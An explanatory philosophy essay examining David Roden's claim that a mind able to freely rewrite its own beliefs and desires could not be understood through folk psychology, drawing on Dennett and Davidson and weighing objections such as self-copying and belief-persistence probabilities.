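# Can a Mind That Can Be Freely Rewritten Be Understood in Terms of Beliefs and Desires?

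## What does it mean to understand a mind, and what does it mean to rewrite one?

People explain and predict one another's behavior mostly in terms of beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. It developed among creatures whose minds change slowly and for reasons that others can usually follow, such as reading a letter, losing an argument, forgetting a name or getting older. The philosopher David Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), argued that talk of beliefs and desires would be of no use for understanding a mind that could change its own beliefs and desires directly, the way a person edits a document. This claim is easy to misread because "understanding" and "rewriting" can each mean several things.

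### Beliefs, desires and an early train

Suppose Ana has a meeting in another city at nine on Wednesday morning. The 6:40 train arrives at 8:30, and the next one arrives at 9:40. Anyone who knows this will predict that Ana will take the 6:40, because they assume she wants to be there when the meeting starts and believes that it starts at nine and that only the early train arrives in time. Philosophers call such beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude, such as believing, wanting or hoping, toward a claim that may be true or false. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, gives the examples of believing that Lima is the capital of Peru and wishing that it were Christmas. An intentional explanation cites the beliefs and desires that make an action reasonable. "Intentional" has a technical meaning here that is wider than "on purpose". It applies to any state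 that is about something, including fears and hunches as well as plans.

Nobody in the office has looked inside Ana's head, but they all take for granted that her beliefs and desires will still be there in the morning. She may change her mind overnight, but people usually do that for reasons others can notice, such as an email moving the meeting or a child falling ill. If Ana could wake up no longer wanting to attend, without any noticeable cause, Tuesday's prediction would be much less reliable.

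Understanding Ana in this way involves predicting what she will do, explaining what she has done, and treating her as answerable to reasons, which means that it makes sense to ask her why she did something and to tell her she should have done otherwise. These three usually go together, but any one of them can fail while the others succeed.

Predicting what someone will do is different from understanding why she does it. A railway company with two years of Ana's ticket records could forecast her Wednesday train without knowing what she wants in the city. If two early trains suited her equally well, her colleagues could not say on Tuesday which she would choose, yet on Wednesday her wish to be there by nine would explain either choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose account of belief is one of the two that matter most here, granted in *True Believers* (1981) that prediction from beliefs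 and desires has limits of this kind. It cannot tell anyone the exact trades a stock trader will make, though it may well tell them that she will not buy utilities today.

Explanation has a different weakness, which is that it is too easy to produce after the fact. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) points out that when people do something unexpected, we first look for a fact they had missed or a goal we had misjudged, and only much later doubt that they are rational. If Ana is not on the 6:40, we suppose that she did not hear the alarm or that somebody moved the meeting, and an explanation of this kind is usually right. But we can explain a piece of furniture in the same way. Dennett imagined crediting the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stood at the center of the civilized world and a strong desire to remain there. This makes sense of the lectern's behavior but teaches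 us nothing, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. An agent that changed all the time would invite such explanations, because somebody could find a belief and a desire to match each new thing it did.

Answerability concerns how people treat one another, and it isn't closely tied to either of the others. Ana's manager may ask why she missed the meeting and will expect a reason or an apology. The office eccentric, whose movements no one can predict, owes the same account. Some things that people predict very well by attributing beliefs and desires to them owe no such account. Dennett wrote that one can play against a chess computer by working out what it "wants" and "knows", whether or not it counts as a moral agent. He also described an asylum attendant who manages an obsessively contrary patient by knowing how the patient will respond to each remark.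 The attendant predicts the patient well enough, but has stopped dealing with the patient as one person deals with another.

### Two accounts of how it works

Dennett called belief-desire prediction the intentional stance and compared it with two other strategies, the physical stance and the design stance. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only physics will help. The intentional stance is more abstract still. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe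 given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The same object can call for different stances. Dennett noted that a chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance toward it, while someone redesigning it takes the design stance and someone repairing it takes the physical stance.

The intentional stance is useful because it lets us predict a lot from little information. In one of Dennett's stories, Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, and a listener hears from her side of the call that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and should pick up a bottle of wine. The listener predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knows physics perfectly can make the same prediction, but only by computing an enormous number of interactions, including the braking at an intersection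 that prevents a collision. Dennett concluded that if the Martian saw only particles, he would miss a real pattern. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point about an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues. Physiology is unlikely to show what these behaviors have in common, but the desire for food does. Ana's behavior can vary in the same way, since she may reach the platform on foot or by taxi, with a ticket on paper or on her phone.

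Dennett concluded from this that to be a believer in the full sense is simply to be a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably across a wide range of cases. On this view, if the stance stopped working altogether on a mind that can be freely rewritten, that mind would have no beliefs, not even hidden ones that a cleverer observer could find.

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) started from a harder case, in which the interpreter does not even share a language with the person she wants to understand. He called her task radical interpretation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes its steps. She notices that a speaker accepts the sentence "Gavagai!" when a rabbit is in view. She collects more such occasions, concludes that speakers of the language accept the sentence when and only when they can see a rabbit, and takes this as support for the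 hypothesis that the sentence is true under just those conditions. But her only evidence is which sentences speakers accept as true, and when. That depends on both what the words mean and what the speakers believe, and she knows neither at the outset.

Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically and that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place about the things in front of them both. Holding these beliefs fixed lets her work out what his words mean. She makes these assumptions out of necessity rather than generosity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson held that having thoughts at all requires satisfying norms of rationality, so if an interpreter cannot find enough consistency in someone's behavior, there is nothing to interpret. She may still ascribe a false belief when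 what she knows about the speaker makes that the more reasonable reading. Rawling describes the procedure as a conceptual exercise meant to show how meaning, belief and evidence are related, and Davidson did not intend it as a manual for fieldwork. Davidson thought it impossible to define any of these mental notions in non-mental terms, and Roden's argument begins from that view.

### The agent that can change any part of itself

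Roden calls a mind that can be freely rewritten a hyperplastic agent. Such an agent can make "arbitrarily fine changes to any part" of its physical makeup or the way it functions, and it remains a hyperplastic agent after making them. Roden took the idea from a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on the goals of intelligent robots. The agent need not be biological, so its "brain" is whatever in it carries out thinking, perception and the control of behavior.

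He calls humans "merely plastic". If the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories, a human who wants to be rid of them might need hours of cognitive behavioral therapy. A hyperplastic agent would find the groups of neurons that hold the memories, find the pathways through which the thought of milk triggers them, and cut the link. It could do the same to any other state that carries information or bears on what it values. An edit is a direct change of this kind to the physical or computational basis of a mental state. Showing Ana a new timetable also changes her beliefs, but it does so by giving her evidence, and anyone who saw her read it can work out what she now thinks.

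Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and allows that a significant degree of it may be impossible in worlds like ours. He is interested in whether anything could come close. A mind could do so in several ways, and it might go far in one and not at all in another.

Who does the editing matters, because a hyperplastic agent that edits itself can at least know that a change is coming. When surgeons operate on a patient, or developers train a language model further, the patient or model may have no say and no warning. To Ana's colleagues, the two cases might look the same on Wednesday morning, but if she had edited herself, they could have asked her on Tuesday what she was planning.

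Edits also vary in how fine they are. A strong sedative crudely changes a great deal at once, while cutting the link between milk and a memory changes almost nothing else. Finer control need not make a mind harder to understand, because an edit that alters a single belief and spares the rest leaves an interpreter with nearly everything she had to work with before. But if there is no limit to how fine the edits can be, any particular belief or desire can be changed.

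How often a mind is rewritten matters only relative to how far ahead we are predicting. If Ana rewrote some part of herself once every ten years, her colleagues could still predict which train she would take almost as well as before. If she did it every few minutes, a prediction made on Tuesday evening would be nearly useless unless the edits happened to leave her travel plans unchanged.

People have no log of how their minds have changed and cannot restore an earlier version. An agent with a log and the ability to restore earlier versions would in one respect be easier to follow than a person, because an observer could look up what had changed. The agent could also undo an edit that had turned out badly.

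The editor's knowledge may be the most important of these, and it is easy to confuse with precision. A surgeon can know exactly which cells she is about to remove and still have little idea what the patient will believe afterward. Roden's definition gives the agent perfect control over its structure but no knowledge of what a structural change will do to its beliefs and desires, and his argument depends on the claim that such knowledge is unavailable. The definition also doesn't specify speed or record-keeping, so it covers both an agent that edits itself constantly without keeping notes and one that makes a single well-documented change a year.

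### Two meanings of "interpretable"

For Davidson and Roden, to interpret an agent is to understand it in terms of beliefs and desires, and an agent is interpretable if someone can do this. Interpretability means something different in machine learning, where mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network by its internal parts and what they compute. This is much closer to Dennett's design stance than to his intentional stance.

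Understanding a mind in one sense does not guarantee understanding it in the other. Dennett reported that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, yet a human player could do reasonably well against them by asking what a rational opponent would do. They were interpretable in the philosopher's sense but, for practical purposes, not in the engineer's. Roden's hyperplastic agent is supposed to be the reverse case. It may know every connection in its own mechanism, but neither it nor anyone else could say what it will believe tomorrow. From here on, "interpretable" by itself has the philosopher's meaning.

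If an agent's mental states can be edited directly, by itself or by others, can anyone, including the agent, still predict what it does, explain what it has done, or hold it answerable to reasons by ascribing beliefs and desires to it? Where one of these fails, which feature of the edits is responsible: who makes them, how fine-grained they are, how fast they happen, the lack of a record, or the editor's ignorance of what they will do?

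## Why would free rewriting make talk of beliefs and desires useless?

Roden answers that neither a hyperplastic agent nor anyone observing it could work out what an edit to its brain would do to its mind. He drew this from anomalous monism, Davidson's account of how mental events relate to physical ones. The account is monist because it holds that mental events are physical events, and anomalous because it holds that they fall under no strict laws when described in mental terms.

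### Three claims that seem to conflict

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), started from three claims:

1. Mental and physical events cause one another. If a man sees that a ship is approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe it. If someone sank the Bismarck, that person's calculations and decisions caused the bodily movements that caused the ship to sink.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that a strict law takes in every condition that could prevent the effect. If the effect still fails to occur, nobody can point to anything further except chance.
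3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The first two claims together seem to rule out the third. If the approaching ship caused the man's belief, and every cause and its effect must fall under a strict law, then there should be a strict law connecting ships to beliefs.

Davidson thought all three claims were true. He argued that one event causes another however we describe them, but a law is a general statement that applies to events only as described in its own vocabulary. Suppose a bomb destroys a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. Then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but newsworthiness doesn't appear in any law of nature. The law that covers the collapse describes the explosion in terms such as pressure and heat. Similarly, some strict law covers the ship and the man's belief,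 but the word "belief" does not appear in it.

Davidson argued that this law must belong to physics. Only physical theory promises a closed system, in which everything that affects a physical event is also physical, whereas many things that aren't mental affect the mind. So the man's coming to believe that a ship is approaching must have a physical description too, which makes it a physical event. The same holds for each particular mental event that causes or results from a physical one. It doesn't follow that everyone who comes to believe this undergoes the same kind of physical event.

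In this account, the mental still depends on the physical. Two events that are physically identical cannot differ mentally, and a person's mind cannot change unless something physical changes. But this dependence gives us no rule for getting from a physical description to a mental one. Davidson compared this to truth in a formal language that can express some arithmetic. We can pick out any one true sentence by its spelling, but no description of spelling, however complicated, fits all the true sentences and only those. He warned against pressing the comparison, because the logician Alfred Tarski had proved the point about truth and Davidson had no such proof about the mind. Even so, he concluded that someone could know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event as such.

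### Why no law leads from the brain to a belief

Davidson's case against strict psychophysical laws begins with a failed attempt to define belief by behavior. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when someone asks him whether there is. This works only if he understands English, heard the sounds as a question and meant to answer it. Each of these conditions is mental, and if we try to replace one with a condition about behavior, we need to add another mental condition. Davidson thought these attempts fail systematically, because beliefs and desires lead to behavior only in combination with further beliefs and desires, without limit, which philosophers call the holism of the mental. Ana's belief that her train leaves at 6:40 takes her to the station only if she also wants to get to the meeting, thinks she can still catch the train, and so on.

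Holism alone does not rule out strict laws, since measurement in physics is holistic too. Davidson's example was length. We can assign lengths to rods only if, whenever one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is also longer than the third. Someone who found three rods that seemed to break this rule could conclude that her test was faulty or that the rods were not rigid. If she gave up the rule itself, she would no longer have a concept of length to apply.

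Talk of beliefs and desires depends on rationality as talk of length depends on this rule. The principle of charity requires the interpreter to find the other person consistent, mostly right and "a lover of the good", and Davidson argues that physics has no counterpart to this requirement. Suppose scientists announced a strict law that anyone whose brain is in a certain state, P, believes that Wednesday's meeting starts at nine. Ana's brain is in state P, but over the next hour she says and does several things that make much more sense if she thinks it starts at ten. An interpreter must be free to revise the belief she ascribed to Ana in light of everything else she learns about her, and the law would rule that out. Davidson thought that if we kept to the law anyway, we would no longer be talking about belief.

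Davidson accepted that there are rough regularities between mental and physical events. If a mental event of one sort has usually accompanied a physical event of another sort, he wrote, this is often a good reason to expect the same in other cases. An anesthetist, for example, knows roughly how much of a drug will make a patient lose track of a conversation. But Davidson denied that anyone could turn such a rule of thumb into a strict law by adding more conditions.

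He had a simpler reason for denying that there are strict laws in purely mental terms, such as a law that anyone with a certain desire and a certain belief will form a certain intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason is that something physical, such as an injury, can always prevent the expected result. This happens to humans occasionally, and usually by accident, but a hyperplastic agent can do it to itself whenever it likes.

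### Roden's argument

Roden asked what would follow for a hyperplastic agent if anomalous monism is true, or if it could be repaired well enough to answer philosophers who think psychology does reduce to physical science. He assumed this without trying to prove it, which is a lot to assume because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, none of Davidson's three claims has come close to general acceptance. Roden thought other kinds of anti-reductionism would serve as well, such as the view, which he associates with Wilfrid Sellars, that people live in a "space of reasons" whose norms we cannot reduce to regularities in behavior.

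In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Every mental event is also a physical event, so everything the agent believes or wants has some physical basis.
2. The agent can change any part of that basis as finely as it likes. For each of its beliefs and desires, there is therefore some edit that would leave it without that belief or desire.
3. The agent does not edit itself at random. It has what Roden calls an Agenda, which is a set of aims for its edits: to stay alive, to remain hyperplastic, and to bring about whatever else is on the list.
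4. No strict laws connect physical states with mental ones, so the agent cannot deduce what it will believe or want after an edit.
5. Rough regularities between its physical and mental states are not a reliable guide either, because the agent may change the structure that made them hold.
6. It follows that the agent cannot reliably foresee the mental results of its edits, and so it cannot state its Agenda in terms of beliefs and desires.
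7. Any generalization about which beliefs and desires the agent will keep can fail because of an edit, and the agent cannot tell which edits would make it fail.
8. Folk psychology relies on such generalizations. It is therefore useless for predicting or understanding the agent, whether the one using it is the agent itself, another hyperplastic agent or a human.

Roden's milk example shows what is wrong with a psychological Agenda. The agent that cut the link between milk and its unpleasant memories could have written its aim as "stop milk from reminding me of those things" or as "make sure that activity in this group of cells no longer sets off activity in that one". It can confirm that it achieved the aim about cells by inspecting them. To conclude that it also achieved the aim about memories, it needs a generalization that links what the cells do to what it remembers.

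Suppose, to add to Roden's story, that the memories are of falling ill after drinking sour milk. The cut might remove only the distress, or it might also remove the agent's belief that sour milk is dangerous or its wish to check the date on the carton. On Davidson's view, no strict law determines which of these has happened, because what the agent now believes depends on how the altered state fits with everything else it thinks and does. Roden concludes that any Agenda the agent has must describe states that the agent can reliably infer from its physical makeup, which excludes beliefs and desires.

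A human surgeon seems to be in an easier position. If she has cut the same pathway in a hundred patients, and each lost one troublesome memory and nothing more, she has good reason to expect the same of the next patient. Davidson could agree, since he accepted rough regularities, so his view alone would not make the effects of editing unforeseeable in practice. Roden therefore needs the further claim that rough regularities also fail. He grants that they may be reliable for creatures whose "basic design and structure" stay fairly constant, such as humans. But he calls the hyperplastic agent "protean", after the sea god Proteus, who could take any shape. Even if it has made the same cut in itself a hundred times, it may have rebuilt the way it stores memories since the last one, so it cannot assume that what held in one phase of its existence will hold in the next.

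The agent also cannot count on keeping the beliefs it has now. Ana's colleagues relied on her beliefs lasting until she met evidence against them, and people assume the same about themselves. This assumption can fail even for humans, who forget things and have strokes. According to Roden, there could be no evidence that an edit would leave a hyperplastic agent's belief intact, however strong the evidence for the belief itself.

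To protect its important beliefs while still editing itself, the agent would have to know which edits would affect them. If it cannot foresee the mental effects of an edit, a change it makes to improve its hearing could also erase a belief it meant to keep. It could stop editing itself altogether, but then it would no longer be using the ability that makes it hyperplastic.

Humans and other hyperplastic agents could not predict it from its beliefs and desires either, for the same reason. Roden adds that Davidson's method for interpreting a complete stranger would fail here, because it depends on the principle of charity, which we can state only in terms of what the stranger believes and wants. An interpreter might see the agent accept the sentence "Gavagai!" when a rabbit ran past. But she could not assume that it would have the same beliefs about rabbits the next time one appeared, even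 if nothing had happened in the meantime to change its mind.

The agent might still be able to plan and to predict itself. Roden says that hyperplastic agents who planned their edits would need "an entirely different idiom" for understanding themselves and one another. He does not describe this idiom, but his argument requires its terms to refer to states that the agent can infer from its physical constitution. In Dennett's terms, the agent might still take the physical stance toward itself, and perhaps the design stance, but it would have no use for the intentional stance.

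### Useless without being false

Roden calls his conclusion the instrumental elimination of folk psychology, and he distinguishes it from theoretical elimination. The best-known case for theoretical elimination is the philosopher Paul Churchland's. He argued that folk psychology is a theory about the causes of human behavior, and that it is false in much the way that chemists' old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston was false. If Churchland is right, Ana never had any beliefs or desires, and a mature neuroscience will explain what was really going on when she caught the train.

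Roden claims only that a hyperplastic agent would gain nothing by describing itself in terms of beliefs and desires. The argument does not require folk psychology to be false of anyone. It grants that the agent has mental states, since it concerns what the agent's edits would do to them. Whether states that the agent can change so easily would still count as beliefs and desires is a separate question. If a city's residents could move the streets every night without knowing where the streets would end up, a map that was accurate when someone drew it would not help anyone find the station a week later.

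Philosophers often use anti-reductionism to defend folk psychology against critics like Churchland. If talk of beliefs and desires was never supposed to match the categories of brain science, a mismatch doesn't show that it is false. Roden accepts this defense but argues that the same gap between the mental and the physical would make folk psychology useless to an agent that edited its mind by editing its brain. Such a hyperplastic agent would have to cross that gap every time it wanted to give itself a particular belief or desire by an edit, whereas humans seldom have to, because they mostly change their minds through evidence, argument and experience.

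The conclusion therefore applies only to hyperplastic agents and to anyone trying to understand them. Folk psychology would remain as useful as ever among ordinary humans, but Roden thinks humans would have to give it up if they turned themselves into hyperplastic agents.

If nobody could make use of a hyperplastic agent's beliefs and desires, it is unclear how it could be an agent at all. Many philosophers hold that an agent must take part in a language or in shared social practices, and Roden acknowledged in 2018 that on such a view a hyperplastic agent is a contradiction in terms. He relies instead on a much less demanding idea of agency from his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, which also discusses hyperplastic agents. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wanted an account of agency that was free of human psychology, so that even nonliving things could qualify. On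 this account, an agent is a system that maintains itself. It has some degree of what Roden calls functional autonomy, the ability to use the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill or getting fitter increases it. Something could have a great deal of functional autonomy without being answerable to reasons. Whether we can make sense of an agent that no one could interpret is a separate dispute.

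### How much Roden claims for the argument

The 2018 version of the argument is shorter and does not mention Davidson's three claims. Roden starts from what he calls a "modest" anti-reductionism, the view that our mental life depends on the physical state of our bodies but that we can neither reduce it to that state nor infer it from that state. In 2015 he had tried to derive the impossibility of such inferences from the absence of psychophysical laws and the claim that the agent's rough regularities would not last, but in 2018 he assumed it. A reader can therefore accept the later version without accepting anomalous monism, but has to grant a point that the earlier version argued for.

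In 2018, Roden was also more cautious about whether such agents could exist. He called hyperplasticity an ideal limit and said he meant the example to be "salutary not demonstrative", a warning to philosophers rather than a proof. The warning is that our ideas about agents and subjects may be "too parochial to travel far beyond our ecological niche". He connected this with what the novelist R. Scott Bakker calls the "semantic apocalypse", the point at which science eliminates meaning and persons altogether.

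Roden argued against the view that any agent descended from us or from our technology, however strange, would still have to be a person, in the sense of someone who can answer for her actions by giving reasons. He cites the philosopher Daryl Wennemann, who takes this view from Kant and would apply it even to robots and computers. Roden argued that the view is false if technology could produce something like a hyperplastic agent.

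## Does the lack of strict laws leave such an agent unable to foresee its own mind?

Roden argues that because no strict laws connect brain states with mental ones, a hyperplastic agent cannot reliably foresee how an edit will change its beliefs and desires. Few philosophers seem to have answered him in print. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Posthuman Life* does not discuss hyperplastic agents. An online reading group worked through the book in the summer of 2015. Synthetic Zero's *Posthuman* (2016) quotes Roden recalling the group's discussions of naturalism and of experiences that people have but cannot adequately describe. The best material for testing the argument therefore comes from Davidson, whose view of the mind Roden borrowed, and from the example of the agent and the milk.

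### Prediction from rules with exceptions

Colin McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, calls a generalization non-strict if it holds only probably, or only other things being equal. People base nearly all their predictions on generalizations with exceptions. Most of us would bet that a dry match will light when struck, though we know that some don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the complaint that nobody seems to know any true strict law that predicts anything, and that science has done quite well anyway.

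A rough rule can be a more reliable basis for prediction than a strict law. A strict law may leave its effect partly to chance, giving it only one chance in two, while a rough rule with exceptions that nobody has listed might hold ninety-nine times in a hundred.

Davidson supposed that most practical knowledge and most science consist of what he called heteronomic generalizations, which we can make exact only by switching to another vocabulary. He called a generalization homonomic if we can keep sharpening it in its own terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* objects that these two categories leave no room for a strict law that mixes mental and physical terms, so anyone who starts from them has already assumed that no such law exists. This objection may damage the case against psychophysical laws, but heteronomic generalizations can still be good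 guides. One critic thought that Davidson's view ruled out explanations such as "believing that one is pregnant causes people to stop smoking". The Encyclopedia answers that the view allows them, as long as nobody claims that they hold without exception.

Davidson remarked that someone who knew the whole physical history of the world might still be unable to predict a mental event. This seems to help Roden, but the remark concerns someone who knows only physical facts. The surgeon with a hundred patients also knows what they said and did afterward, and the agent is in her position. If it remembers or has recorded what it believed when its brain was in various states, it has the kind of evidence from which Davidson thought people could form reasonable expectations.

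The 2018 version of the argument has a similar problem, because Roden assumed there that mental life is not "inferable" from physical state. If he meant that nobody can infer beliefs from physical facts alone, Davidson would agree, but the agent could still infer them from physical facts together with past experience. If he meant that past experience doesn't help either, then the agent couldn't foresee its own mind, but an anesthetist also couldn't rely on past cases to choose a dose. That assumption seems too strong to be the "modest" one he said he was making.

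### What a changing agent can still rely on

Roden answers that a hyperplastic agent may have changed its design since it last made a similar cut, but this doesn't apply to the anesthetist's patients. In 2018 Roden made the claim about hyperplastic agents more strongly, writing that they would "lack structural invariance beyond the bare fact of hyperplasticity itself".

That goes further than his definition, which requires only that the agent be able to change any part of itself. An agent that could rebuild its memory but hasn't done so for ten years meets the definition as fully as one that rebuilds it every night. An agent that rebuilt its memory last week may well know that it did, since Roden expects it to plan its edits in terms of its physical makeup. If it kept a record of its structure when it made the earlier cuts, it can compare that with its present structure. If the two match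 closely, it has about as much reason as the surgeon to expect the same result. If they don't, it knows that the result may differ.

Roden could answer that the agent doesn't know which changes matter. Because any belief can depend on any other, a change to the agent's hearing might alter what the taste of milk leads it to believe, and the agent can't work this out from physics. This is a serious problem for an agent that has changed many things at once, but one that changes one thing at a time and checks the result can learn roughly which changes affect which beliefs, much as doctors learned which brain injuries affect speech. It can never be sure it has found every connection, but its best guess may still be good.

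Roden's reply may also prove too much. The agent's Agenda includes staying alive and remaining hyperplastic. If an agent that keeps changing can't trust any rough generalization from its past, it can't trust the ones it uses to judge which edits are safe. Roden would presumably say that the agent can work out from its structure whether it will survive, as an engineer works out whether a bridge will stand without one of its struts, and that nobody can do the same for beliefs. But engineers also use rules of thumb and trials of similar structures, and an agent of any complexity would have to do so too. If these methods are good enough to predict survival, Roden needs to explain why they are never good enough to predict beliefs. Davidson's work supplies one reason, which is that anyone who ascribes a belief must be ready to revise the ascription in light of everything else the agent says and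 does. This gives us reason to expect exceptions to rough generalizations about belief, but it doesn't show that there would be many.

### How long a belief lasts

Roden also argues that the agent cannot count on keeping a belief, because one of its own edits could always remove it. But a stroke tonight could remove Ana's belief about the 6:40 train, and her colleagues still expect her at nine because such a stroke is unlikely. We can't tell how likely an agent is to lose a belief just from knowing that it can edit its beliefs.

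Suppose that on any given day there is a fixed chance, p, that an edit removes a particular belief, regardless of what happened on other days. The chance that the belief is still there after n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Three invented values of p give very different results:

| Daily chance of losing the belief | Still there after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
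| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

If the agent has a 0.001 chance of losing the belief each day, it takes almost two years before the agent is more likely to have lost the belief than to have kept it. If the daily chance is 0.1, it takes a week.

Whether a rate of edits is too high depends on how long an interpreter needs. At a rate of 0.1, someone who has to watch the agent around rabbits for a month to work out what it means by "Gavagai!" will usually end up describing a belief the agent no longer has. Someone who already speaks the agent's language can ask, which might take an hour. If edits are equally likely at any time of day, the chance that the agent loses the belief within that hour is less than half a percent. So an agent that is fairly easy to follow for someone who speaks its language could be nearly unintelligible to a stranger.

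Holism makes prediction harder than the table suggests, which is a point in Roden's favor. Predicting which train Ana will take requires more than one belief. Suppose the prediction depends on twenty beliefs and desires, and an agent in her place has a 0.001 chance of losing each one on any given day. If the losses are independent, the chance that the agent still has all twenty after a month is only about 0.55. That chance rises toward 0.97 if an edit that removes one tends to remove the others too, because the losses then fall on the same days. If the daily chance of each loss is 0.1 and the losses are independent, the agent has only about a one in eight chance of keeping all twenty for even a single day.

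Roden could also deny that anyone is entitled to assume a fixed rate of editing. An agent that can change anything about itself can change how often it edits itself, and he thinks it cannot know whether a given edit will remove a given belief. An observer who has just met the agent may have little evidence about when it will edit itself, but the agent has more because it decides when to edit. It can put "no edits before Wednesday evening" on its Agenda without mentioning a belief or a desire, so the Agenda still meets Roden's requirement. Its resolve not to edit itself is also a mental state, but without an edit it could lose that resolve only in the ways people lose theirs. Until Wednesday evening, its beliefs would be about as secure as Ana's, and anyone who had reason to trust its promise could predict which train it would take. An agent under someone else's control could not make that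 promise, so its observers would need one from whoever did the editing.

### What the agent must know to edit a memory

Before the agent in Roden's example can cut the link between milk and its unpleasant memories, it has to locate the neurons involved. To do that, it must know which activity goes with which memory, so an agent that can make the cut already has some of the knowledge that, according to the argument, it lacks.

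Davidson's distinction between particular events and kinds of events gives Roden a possible reply. Davidson wrote that physical science cannot explain mental events as a class but can explain particular ones when we know which physical events they are. The agent might drink some milk, notice the memory return and observe which cells became active at that moment. It would then know which physical event this episode of remembering was, without knowing any law. But the agent wants to be rid of the memory in the future. To expect the cut to achieve this, it has to assume that the memory would have involved the same cells next time, which is a generalization, however rough, from one occasion to others.

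Roden may be able to accept that much. He wrote that the agent cannot assume that generalizations from "one phase of its existence" will extend into another, which allows generalizations that hold within a phase. If so, the agent can foresee the mental results of any edit too small to begin a new phase, and cutting one link between milk and a memory seems that small. For the agent never to be able to foresee such results, each edit would have to make its past experience irrelevant to predicting the results of the next.

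He might instead say that the milk case is unusually easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anomalous monism covers only propositional attitudes. Pains and tickles seem to fall outside it, because they have no propositional content and so cannot be premises or conclusions in reasoning. An agent might therefore be able to foresee that a cut will relieve its distress at the taste of milk, but not what it will believe about sour milk.

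This position is reasonable but narrower than Roden's. He said the agent could alter any other state that carries information or bears on what it values, and Davidson listed remembering among the propositional attitudes. The narrower position would also let the agent put a psychological aim on its Agenda, since it could reliably reduce its own distress.

Even that aim could be hard to check if the change were slight. In the passage that Synthetic Zero quotes, Roden suggests that we can hear and report a very small difference between two pitches but cannot remember it. An agent with the same limitation could not compare a faint unease before the cut with a slightly fainter one afterward. It could still easily notice a large change, such as milk no longer making it miserable.

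### Trying the edit on a copy

Davidson's interpreter works from what a speaker says and does, without having to examine his brain, so the lack of psychophysical laws doesn't hinder her. Roden objects that her method relies on the principle of charity, but it relies on charity just as much when she interprets humans, and it works with them. If the method fails with a hyperplastic agent, the reason must be that the agent changes before she has finished interpreting it, which depends on how often it edits itself.

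The agent could foresee the effects of an edit by making a copy of itself, editing the copy and interpreting that. Interpreting the agent itself after the edit would come too late to help it plan. Suppose the edited copy drinks fresh milk without distress, still refuses sour milk and still checks the date on the carton. The agent can then make the same edit to itself. It doesn't need a law linking pathways to beliefs, because it can rely on a principle Davidson accepts, that there is no mental difference without a physical difference. If the copy is physically just as the agent would be after the edit, the agent can expect to have the copy's beliefs.

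This comes close to using a psychophysical law. If the mental depends on the physical in this way, then "anything in exactly this total physical state has these beliefs" has no exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think that such dependence is inconsistent with denying strict laws. Davidson thought the two were consistent, and compared the way moral properties may depend on descriptive ones even though we can't define them in descriptive terms. Whoever is right, a generalization about one total state is very useful to an agent that can put a second system into the state it is considering, though it is no use to a psychologist, who never meets two people in the same state.

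Copying would be pointless if nothing in the universe were regular. The philosophers Hemmo and Shenker set that possibility aside as uninteresting and ask how the mental could be anomalous in a universe that is largely as physics describes it. In such a universe, two physically identical systems in identical circumstances will keep behaving alike, apart from chance.

Roden could object that his definition does not guarantee that the agent can copy itself, and that copying might be much harder for a biological agent than for a digital one. He could add that, on Davidson's view, what a belief is about depends partly on its causes, so a copy that has spent its whole existence in a test room might not share all the agent's beliefs about the world outside, however similar their brains. Finally, no trial covers every circumstance, so the copy may behave sensibly for a month before its response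 to an unfamiliar cheese shows that it has lost more than anyone noticed.

The copy would also be hyperplastic, and might start editing itself during the trial. The agent would then learn what it would believe just after the first edit, but would have to interpret the copy again after each later one. The agent would also have to avoid editing itself until the trial ended, or the results would apply to a version of itself that no longer existed. An agent that edited itself every few minutes would therefore learn little from a month-long trial.

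Copying would help a slower agent even when the trial went badly. If the agent could make no sense of the edited copy, it would learn to avoid that edit before trying it on its own brain.

### If beliefs are functional states

Even an agent that could not copy itself might be able to foresee its own mind if Davidson is wrong about what beliefs are. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. On their account, Ana's belief that her train leaves at 6:40 is the state that was caused by reading the timetable and that, together with her wish to be at the meeting, causes her to set her alarm for 5:30. Systems made of different materials could have a state with that role.

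Roden's definition allows a hyperplastic agent to change its functional structure as well as its physical structure. If functionalists are right, the agent can change its beliefs by making the right functional changes. It could design a state with the causal role of a belief that the train leaves at 6:40, install it, and know what it would then believe. It might make engineering mistakes, but knowing what its states would do would be enough to settle which beliefs they were.

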